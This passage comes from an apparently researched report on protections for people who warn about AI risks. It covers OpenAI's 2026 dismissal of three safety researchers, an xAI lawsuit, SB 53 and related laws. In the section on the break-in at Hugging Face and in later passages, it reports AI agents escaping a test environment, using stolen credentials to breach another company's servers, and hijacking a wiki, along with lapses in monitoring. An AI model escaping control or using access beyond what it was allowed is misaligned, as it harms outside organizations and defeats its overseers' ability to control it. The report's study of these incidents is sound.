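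In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading AI companies of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build ever more powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). He later repeated his warning in testimony. In Hirschman's terms, he combined exit with voice. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that his resignation caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field.

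Some people still at OpenAI were just as blunt. On September 10, Mikita Balesni posted that he worked there and thought AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans." Jasmine Wang, responding to Coxon's resignation, wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. On October 1, less than three weeks after Korbak's post, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed all three.

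The evidence that OpenAI punished the three researchers for their posts is weak, although the timing suggests it. Other AI employees were posting similar things, and hundreds of OpenAI staff had signed the July letter. By the researchers' accounts, the company did not give their public opinions as a reason. The reasons it gave concerned how they handled information.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

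The dismissals followed a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July. A swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and get information for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

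OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examine its internal records. They had six days (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*), and they called their own investigation "brief." Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about security lapses. In a September 2 statement (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), he told OpenAI that it had "failed to release the logs."

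Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar and 19 other House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to OpenAI on October 29, citing *The New York Times*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the warnings.

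If the newspaper's account is right, the two employees, much like Eric Reiner at 3M, reported a specific failing to people who could fix it but had a commercial reason to carry on. In late October OpenAI said its new monitors, tested on a replay of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests better monitoring could have helped, although engineers who build a monitor after an incident already know what it needs to catch.

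### Three people's accounts of their dismissal

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says that OpenAI's head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In their joint letter, the three argue that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood.

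Balesni had also worked on the investigation. His other work was on monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes out. He was trying to get several AI companies to promise to preserve this ability, which required talking to outsiders. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of his work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

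Wang, a program manager on the safety team, says that OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's account for recruiting. According to Wang, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not, and the executive's messages kept arriving among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

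Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI initially said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). After they published their letter, the company added that they had broken clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

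OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to give outside auditors a place inside OpenAI, keep its models monitorable, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers.

More details emerged later in October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September. It asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

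The investigation reportedly began after *The Information*, a technology news site, published an article on September 1 about OpenAI's Astra model. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. The three say they were not the source and had no motive to be, because the article undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits.

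OpenAI found that some of the Signal chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. This setting can hide a leak, but many people use it for ordinary privacy. Here it mainly removed evidence that might have settled the matter in either side's favor.

OpenAI also had reasons to worry about leaks that were unrelated to safety researchers. A few weeks earlier, authorities had arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

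### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation and that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not denied that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. Wang acknowledges opening a sensitive email, so at least one of the events behind the dismissals probably happened, however serious it was.

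The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether any confidential information reached outsiders without permission, and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Both could be partly right about the rules, because OpenAI may have had clear general policies on confidential information but no settled policy on what a technical contact could tell an auditor during an unprecedented investigation.

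The public does not know what information OpenAI believes the three shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while the *Journal* referred to model designs. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but as of October 9 it had not given specific reasons. The three had also heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them.

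In their October letter, the 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a November 13 deadline for answers and asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

The most useful question may be whether OpenAI has dismissed other staff for similar infractions. A search for the source of a leak will turn up many minor infractions, especially among people whose jobs involve talking to outsiders. Leopold Aschenbrenner says his 2024 dismissal also followed such a search. If OpenAI also dismisses sales or engineering staff for similar infractions, its account of the 2026 dismissals becomes much more believable, but if it usually gives them a warning, the researchers' account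 becomes much more believable.

### A lawsuit against xAI and some quieter departures

In June 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and SpaceX. He alleges that xAI fired him for repeatedly warning its leaders about the risks of its chatbot Grok and arguing for stronger safeguards. According to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), his concerns included security vulnerabilities, bias and harmful outputs. Reuters reported that Kim had been due to discuss some of them internally before his employment ended.

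When the suit became public, xAI had not responded in detail to Kim's allegations, and no court had tested them. A planned discussion never took place, which may look suspicious but doesn't show why the company dismissed him. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, as the cases against 3M did, it could produce better evidence, but a settlement or protective order could still keep that evidence from the public.

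Other people left with less conflict. In one week in August, OpenAI's head of ethics, head of safety and chief futurist left or announced that they were leaving, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios attributed the company's recent personnel changes mainly to strategy, as co-founder Greg Brockman built a new leadership team before a planned public offering. The chief futurist was presumably Joshua Achiam, who had criticized the "Right to Warn" letter. The Next Web reports that he received the title in February, when OpenAI disbanded his Mission Alignment team after 16 months.

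According to The Next Web, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was the latest of several senior safety figures the company had lost or reorganized out of their roles in two years. These changes could reflect a declining interest in safety, or ordinary turnover in an industry where employers compete hard for staff. Outsiders can learn little from a departure unless the person explains it, as Jan Leike did in 2024 when he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

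### Whether the dismissals silenced other people

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear the consequences. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI's messages about their dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak." Wang said the lesson for those colleagues was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next."

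This testimony comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and had an interest in how others saw their dismissal. They had worked closely with the people they describe and may well be right, but they offer no names or numbers. Anyone too afraid to speak out is also unlikely to admit that fear to a reporter. OpenAI's memo is no better evidence, because a company that did punish dissent would say the same thing. A count of how many OpenAI employees publicly criticized the company before and after October 1 would be better evidence than either.

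Even if OpenAI is telling the truth, the dismissals could discourage dissent, because staff may wrongly infer that the three were punished for speaking up. Morrison and Milliken described this kind of mistaken inference. OpenAI's staff knew that the three were outspoken, but not what they had supposedly done wrong. An employer may have good reasons not to publish details of a misconduct case, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. But as the three point out, if conduct that seemed normal in September led to dismissal in October, their colleagues have to guess what is allowed.

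This uncertainty raises *q*, the chance of retaliation in the rule for deciding whether to speak, most sharply for conduct near the unclear line. Posting a general opinion about AI is probably not much riskier than before. An employee considering an evaluator's follow-up question has more to worry about, because Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with an evaluator it had invited in. Employees may therefore give auditors shorter answers and ask for legal approval more often, which the public would not notice.

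The effect may not be large. Fear of reprisal did not predict reporting in the federal survey, and the three researchers published a detailed letter a week after losing their jobs. OpenAI's old exit terms would have made publishing it very expensive.

### Opinions and specific facts

Before the dismissals, OpenAI employees could evidently criticize the company in public without losing their jobs. It was less clear that they could safely share internal information. The table below sorts the year's cases at OpenAI by what people shared and with whom.

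| What people conveyed | Audience | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal estimate of risk | The public | Balesni's post about a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone | No known penalty for the post |
| A request for a policy | The public and the US government | 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter | No known penalty |
| A specific failing | Executives | Two employees warned about poor monitoring in tests | Executives said the tests had to move fast |
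| Information for an investigation | An evaluator that OpenAI had invited in | Korbak's contact with METR | Dismissal, which he says was over how he communicated |
| Details of model designs | An outside researcher | What OpenAI reportedly suspected all three of sharing | Dismissal; the three deny sharing secrets |

The pattern broadly supports the idea that staff may share general opinions but not specific internal facts. The fourth row complicates this because OpenAI had chosen to share internal facts with METR, and the dispute is about how much Korbak could say in a conversation he was supposed to have.

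Publicly stated opinions had some effect in 2026. After Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in, several executives of leading AI companies joined calls to avert disaster. On September 12 Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The break-in alone might have led to this promise, so it is hard to say how much the public warnings contributed. The warnings probably made it harder for OpenAI to treat the break-in as a one-off technical problem.

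Even so, outsiders can do little with an opinion alone. A regulator cannot test Balesni's 10% estimate or order a company to reduce it. The estimate carries weight partly because people assume he knows something the public does not, but he doesn't say in his post whether he based it on internal evidence or on public arguments. People at other companies and universities hold similar views without any inside knowledge.

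The people affected by OpenAI's agents needed specific facts. By early October, the company had alerted more than 100 organizations to what it called misaligned agent activity. In one incident, its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and OpenAI reportedly knew about this for months before independent researchers revealed it. The site's operators needed to know that someone else's software was running on their servers, and hearing that OpenAI employees feared human extinction would not have helped them. Similarly, the men in the Tuskegee study needed their diagnosis more than a doctor's general doubts about research ethics.

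Investigators can sometimes force companies to hand over facts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But investigators have to know what to ask for. The two employees' warning about monitoring, for example, would have helped because it identifies a problem, a rough date and the executives who would have to explain their reply.

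Companies have a good argument for keeping some facts secret. Rivals or hostile governments could use the design of a leading model, and an employee who publishes it cannot take it back. But outsiders mostly need to know what went wrong, what the tests found, who raised an alarm and what managers did about it, and insiders could usually describe these things without explaining how to build the model.

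The Astra case is difficult because, by *The Information*'s account, the feature that made the model perform better also made its reasoning harder to monitor. An employee who explained the danger in detail would have revealed something valuable to competitors. But the broad conclusion could be public without the design. The three researchers quote a public statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction." A statement like this, backed by test results, would give regulators something to act on while revealing little to competitors about how to copy the model.

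Employees who share material with outsiders have to decide which details to remove. Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Balesni in 2026 both say they took out the sensitive parts first, and both lost their jobs after OpenAI accused them of mishandling information. If employees can learn what they may share only by breaking the rules, the cautious ones will share only opinions. Evaluators with what the three researchers call "employee-like" access could find some of the facts themselves, so fewer employees would have to make this decision alone. The three fear that OpenAI will use their dismissals as a reason to limit that access. OpenAI says it remains committed to bringing evaluators in.

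## Laws that protect people who report AI risks

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, so OpenAI did not have to prove misconduct to dismiss three safety researchers in 2026. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing a worker for reporting wrongdoing or danger through a channel the law recognizes. The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector workers. Congress has protected particular groups, such as railroad and food company employees, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. AI workers are not among them, so they depend mainly on the law of the state where they work, which for most of them is California.

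### How a whistleblower law is built

A whistleblower law has six main parts: who is covered, what they may report, to whom, the burden of proof in court, the remedy for a worker who wins, and whether a contract can override the law. A gap in one part can make the others useless. For example, a generous remedy does not help a contractor if the law covers only employees.

Many laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, but some also protect people who warn of a serious danger when nobody has broken a law. For example, the statute for federal employees protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). Such protection is important for AI because regulators have not yet written rules for many of the dangers that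 insiders worry about.

The burden of proof matters because employers seldom admit to retaliation. Under the rule that favors workers most, a worker only has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. If the law protected Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo and he could prove that it contributed to his dismissal in 2024, OpenAI would have had to show that it would have dismissed him for the alleged leak alone.

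Without such a rule, the worker may be unable to prove retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

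American courts usually let adults sign away their rights, so a broad confidentiality agreement can remove the protection of a whistleblower law unless the law forbids such waivers. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to rely on that.

### California's general law

The most important law for AI insiders, California Labor Code section 1102.5, predates the AI industry and covers public and private employees in every industry (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). It protects those who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, so an honest mistake does not remove protection. The law also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

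Courts apply the contributing-factor rule to these cases. California also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. The civil penalty, which goes to the employee, is at most $10,000 for each violation. Median pay for an Anthropic engineer, including equity, is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than a week of that pay, and a lawsuit for damages is the larger threat to a company.

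One weakness of section 1102.5 for AI workers is that it does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that releases a model despite tests showing that users could get it to help them make a biological weapon. A safety tester who reported this to the government would have had no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release was illegal.

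The law also does not stop employers from acting against people who disclose trade secrets, and much of what an AI insider knows is a trade secret. A 2016 federal law partly addresses this by giving immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

### What SB 53 added

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties.

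The law helps people who report AI risks partly by setting rules for AI developers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any California employee who reasonably believes that a company has broken one of these rules can report it under section 1102.5.

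This changes Jacob Hilton's 2024 example of a company that breaks its own safety promises. It is now illegal in California for a large developer to break a promise in its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A researcher who reports the violation to the state attorney general has legal protection.

Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework. Bullock and Arnold warned in 2025 that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 creates a milder version of this problem. It lists topics that a framework must cover, but a company that describes its approach vaguely gives its employees less to report.

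SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only from a "covered employee," meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The danger must be specific and substantial and must result from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

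- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticizes these limits. They exclude any cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large, and hundreds of deaths if they occur in separate incidents. As written, a risk to 49 lives is not enough. An employee who sees a worrying test result can rarely estimate how many people the problem might kill, and federal workers who were unsure how serious a problem was were less likely to report it. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is great enough, but they may not know what a court would accept as reasonable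 cause.

Covered employees can take a warning to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not one of these recipients. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel.

The older section 1102.5 forbids a "rule, regulation, or policy" that blocks reporting, which might not cover an agreement with one employee. SB 53 also forbids contracts that do this, though only for covered employees. It has the same contributing-factor rule, and judges can order a company to keep or reinstate an employee while a case continues. When deciding whether to do so, they must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

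What happens after a report is less certain. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The attorney general may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the public will get an annual summary without names. In the rule for deciding whether to speak, SB 53 lowers *q*, the chance of retaliation, but does much less to raise *p*, the chance that speaking stops the harm.

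### Did late amendments hollow out the law?

Winshell (2025) argues in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Opponents had strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions. When asked about the amendments just after the bill passed, its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details. His office later said it could not name the people and organizations involved.

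The criticism is right that the final law covers fewer people than the early draft did. An earlier analysis for the California Legislature describes protection for "employees and contractors" of large developers, and the early draft also covered subcontractors and unpaid advisers. A later analysis lists "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes. The final law also protects only some employees when they warn of a danger that breaks no law.

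Other parts of the bill became stronger. The early draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered it to more than 50. The final law also mentions contracts, which the early draft did not. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but it applies to breaking the transparency rules, not to retaliation. The amendments removed much of the protection for contractors and ordinary staff, but "illusion" is too strong a word for the protection safety staff received.

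Lawmakers have reasons to limit which workers and disclosures the law protects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, noted that covering contractors might require companies to set up more reporting channels and legal frameworks. Staff who work on catastrophic risk are also better able than other employees to judge it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees.

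Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, objects to the court orders that can block a dismissal. It reports that some people were calling the bill the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act." It argues that an employee who expected to be fired could file a weak claim and have the dismissal frozen for months, because a judge needs only reasonable cause to issue the order and an appeal does not suspend it. The company might then pay to settle a claim it would have won. The post also argues that reporting every complaint to the board would give lawyers material for unrelated lawsuits, and that companies would respond with box-checking.

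The post's worry about weak claims is reasonable but overstated. To issue an order, a judge needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, not merely that the employee made a report. The order cannot stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. California's general law already offers similar orders to employees in every industry.

Protecting company secrets is a better reason to limit who may receive a report than who may make one. An infrastructure engineer who writes confidentially to the attorney general exposes the company's secrets no more than a safety researcher who does the same. Lack of expertise is a stronger reason to limit who may report, since a law protecting more employees would bring in more mistaken reports. But at 3M and Tuskegee, the people officially responsible for judging the risk were often the ones who dismissed it.

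### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Both laws mainly put duties on companies.

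General whistleblower statutes in Illinois and New York already protect warnings about danger, so workers there do not have to rely on the new laws. Illinois protects any employee with a good-faith belief that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety. New York's similar rule also covers contractors, and a risk to one person can be enough. An engineer in an AI company's New York office may therefore have better protection when warning about a lawful but dangerous model than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

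In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that it would begin to protect reports about the EU's AI Act in August 2026. They expected it to apply to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, which excludes most staff at American developers. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who go to the press if official channels have failed or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

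Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed an EU code of practice in which they promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks learned through work for the company. The promise seems to cover contractors, and it applies even if the risk involves no breach of the law. But the companies made this promise to regulators, and a dismissed worker probably could not sue over it directly.

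### What changes when a company goes public

OpenAI's planned public offering would bring its employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Employees cannot sign these rights away, even by agreeing to private arbitration. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of a public company's contractors, so a tester at an outside firm might have a claim.

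The SEC already has some authority over private companies. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede communication with the agency, including through a confidentiality agreement. The agency doesn't have to show that the agreement stopped a particular person from reporting. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's contracts in 2024 relied on securities law while the company was still private. The SEC also pays people 10% to 30% of the money when their tips lead to penalties above $1 million.

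Securities law prohibits deceiving investors and does not require a company to make its AI models safer. An employee who learns that a company has hidden a dangerous test result from shareholders may have a strong case. But companies that go public usually publish long lists of risks, and it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a possible catastrophe if it has told investors its models might cause one.

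### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025 with support from both parties. The House version is H.R.3460. The table compares the act with California's two laws.

| | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53's own protections | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
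| What | Violations of law | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Violations of federal law, dangers the company fails to respond to properly, security lapses that could allow theft |
| To whom | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to fix the problem | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues able to fix the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
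| Proof | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | Contributing factor |
| Remedy | Damages, penalty of up to $10,000 | Court orders, legal fees and remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Contracts | Bans rules and policies that block reports | Bans contracts too | Rights cannot be waived |

It is disputed whether workers can recover damages under SB 53. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two whistleblower lawyers complain that the law does not explicitly let workers recover compensation for economic harm or distress. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a worker who sued would be entitled to damages. The courts will probably have to settle this.

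Gitau and colleagues support the federal bill and work for groups that campaign for such laws, but they propose a long list of amendments. They object most to the phrase covering dangers that a company fails to "appropriately respond" to. Under it, the worker would have to prove that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate, and a company could point to any response as a defense. In 1999, for example, 3M could have cited the committee that was waiting for a validated measurement while Richard Purdy pressed it to act.

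The only legal violations the bill covers are also federal ones, although the states have written most of the rules for AI developers. It would not protect an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 unless the breach also involved a federal violation or a serious danger. Gitau and colleagues propose covering state AI laws and protecting outside evaluators, who often have access to unreleased models but no contract of their own with the developer. They also propose letting judges protect a worker's job during a case and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation.

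Another proposed amendment concerns equity, which makes up about half of an Anthropic engineer's pay. Courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts as lost pay, so "double back pay" might leave out the largest part of what a worker loses. The bill would stop companies from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want it to also ban agreements that could discourage people from reporting, as the SEC rule does. OpenAI's exit terms could discourage people even if the company never sued anyone.

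The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By the end of that month, it was unclear whether senators working on a bipartisan AI safety bill could introduce one before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

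A federal law could also reduce protection. The Senate negotiators' draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode SB 53's transparency rules without passing whistleblower protection, section 1102.5 would probably remain in force, but California employees would have fewer violations to report.

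### Four people with the same concern

Suppose a large AI developer in California finds in testing that its new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Managers plan to release it next week anyway, and four people want to warn someone. In one version of the case, the company's published framework promises to fix such problems before release. In the other, the framework makes no such promise, and the company has broken no law.

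| Reporter | Release breaks the framework | Release breaks no law | If the federal bill passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on staff, who tells the attorney general | Protected | Protected if the belief in a catastrophic risk is reasonable | Protected if the company's response was inadequate |
| Infrastructure engineer on staff, who tells the attorney general | Protected | Probably not protected | Same as the evaluator |
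| Independent contractor, who tells the attorney general | Probably not protected | Not protected | Same as the evaluator |
| Any of them, who tells a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The safety evaluator is in the best position. If the company dismissed the evaluator a month after the report, the evaluator could ask a judge for reinstatement while the case continued, and the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed the evaluator even without the report. The evaluator should still be careful about what to hand over, because federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers reports of suspected violations and so fits the first version of the case better than the second.

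Protection also depends on whom the evaluator tells. None of the laws in the comparison lists an independent testing organization as a recipient of protected reports. Even if Tomek Korbak had warned METR about a catastrophic danger before OpenAI dismissed him, SB 53 would not have protected that warning.

Whether the law protects the infrastructure engineer depends on how courts interpret "covered employee." The definition of a critical safety incident includes some thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that anyone responsible for information security might therefore be covered. On a narrower reading, only the safety team would be. An engineer who keeps the training computers running has a weaker argument than one who secures them, and would have to be dismissed and then sue to find out whether the law applies.

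Contractors have little protection in California, although AI companies use them to test models and look for dangerous behavior. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they were an employee. In some cases, Section 1102.5 also treats a business that gets workers through a labor contractor as an employer, which could help someone supplied by a staffing agency. A freelance tester who reported a risk would usually lose the next contract. More outsiders will soon be in this position. In September 2026, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors, and leading developers signed a White House accord promising to use external auditors.

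No version protects a person who goes to a newspaper. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government say SB 53 bans agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly, but the statute covers only reports to the listed recipients. Someone who gave a reporter the test results could be fired and sued over trade secrets.

Yet newspaper reports ended the Tuskegee study and exposed the plutonium injections after quieter complaints had failed. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure of unclassified information when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Their proposal resembles the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter and faces the same objection, that each employee would decide whether the official channels had failed. For the most dangerous technical details, a confidential government office is a better recipient than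 a newspaper, provided the office can act.

### Whether protection and rewards change behavior

Legal protection would be of little use unless people who stay silent are thinking about the consequences of speaking, and two studies suggest that many are. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used the fact that US states raise their unemployment benefits at different times and by different amounts. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly but do not change how dangerous a workplace is. When benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace safety regulator.

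This study is better evidence than surveys because it measures what people did, not how they explained it. It seems to conflict with the federal employee survey, in which fear of reprisal did not predict reporting. But federal employees are harder to dismiss than private-sector workers, so they may have worried less about losing their jobs. The study is less informative about AI companies, where unemployment benefits are tiny compared with a researcher's pay. A law that protects employees' equity would be the equivalent of higher benefits there.

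*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the study of 216 frauds that found retaliation against most of the named employees who reported them, also examined rewards. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales attribute the difference to a federal law that lets people who expose fraud against the government, which pays for much of health care, sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, and the sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, but the gap is large and in the direction we would expect if rewards encourage reporting.

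No American law rewards people for reporting dangerous AI as such. Adding a reward *R*, paid only if the report succeeds, changes the rule for deciding whether to speak to

*p* × (*B* + *R*) > *q* × *C*

A reward for success does little when success is unlikely. In the invented starting case, where *p* was 0.05, *B* was 100 and the right side was 20, the reward would have to exceed 300, three times *B*, the importance of stopping the harm, before the insider spoke. If a regulator able to act raised *p* to 0.25, the insider would speak with no reward.

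A reward would also need a funding source. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received 30% of a penalty, the largest share the SEC pays, would get at most $300,000 per violation. That is far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI.

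## Reporting channels inside and outside AI companies

The law affects what happens to insiders after they report, but whether a report stops anything depends on who receives it and what that person can and will do. The leading AI developers now have formal reporting channels, and OpenAI's is the easiest to examine because the company has published its full policy.

### One concern, step by step

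Suppose an OpenAI engineer learns that colleagues skipped a test that the company's Preparedness Framework requires before a model's release. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets the engineer raise the problem with colleagues or a manager, take it to the Compliance team, or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Interns and contractors can report too.

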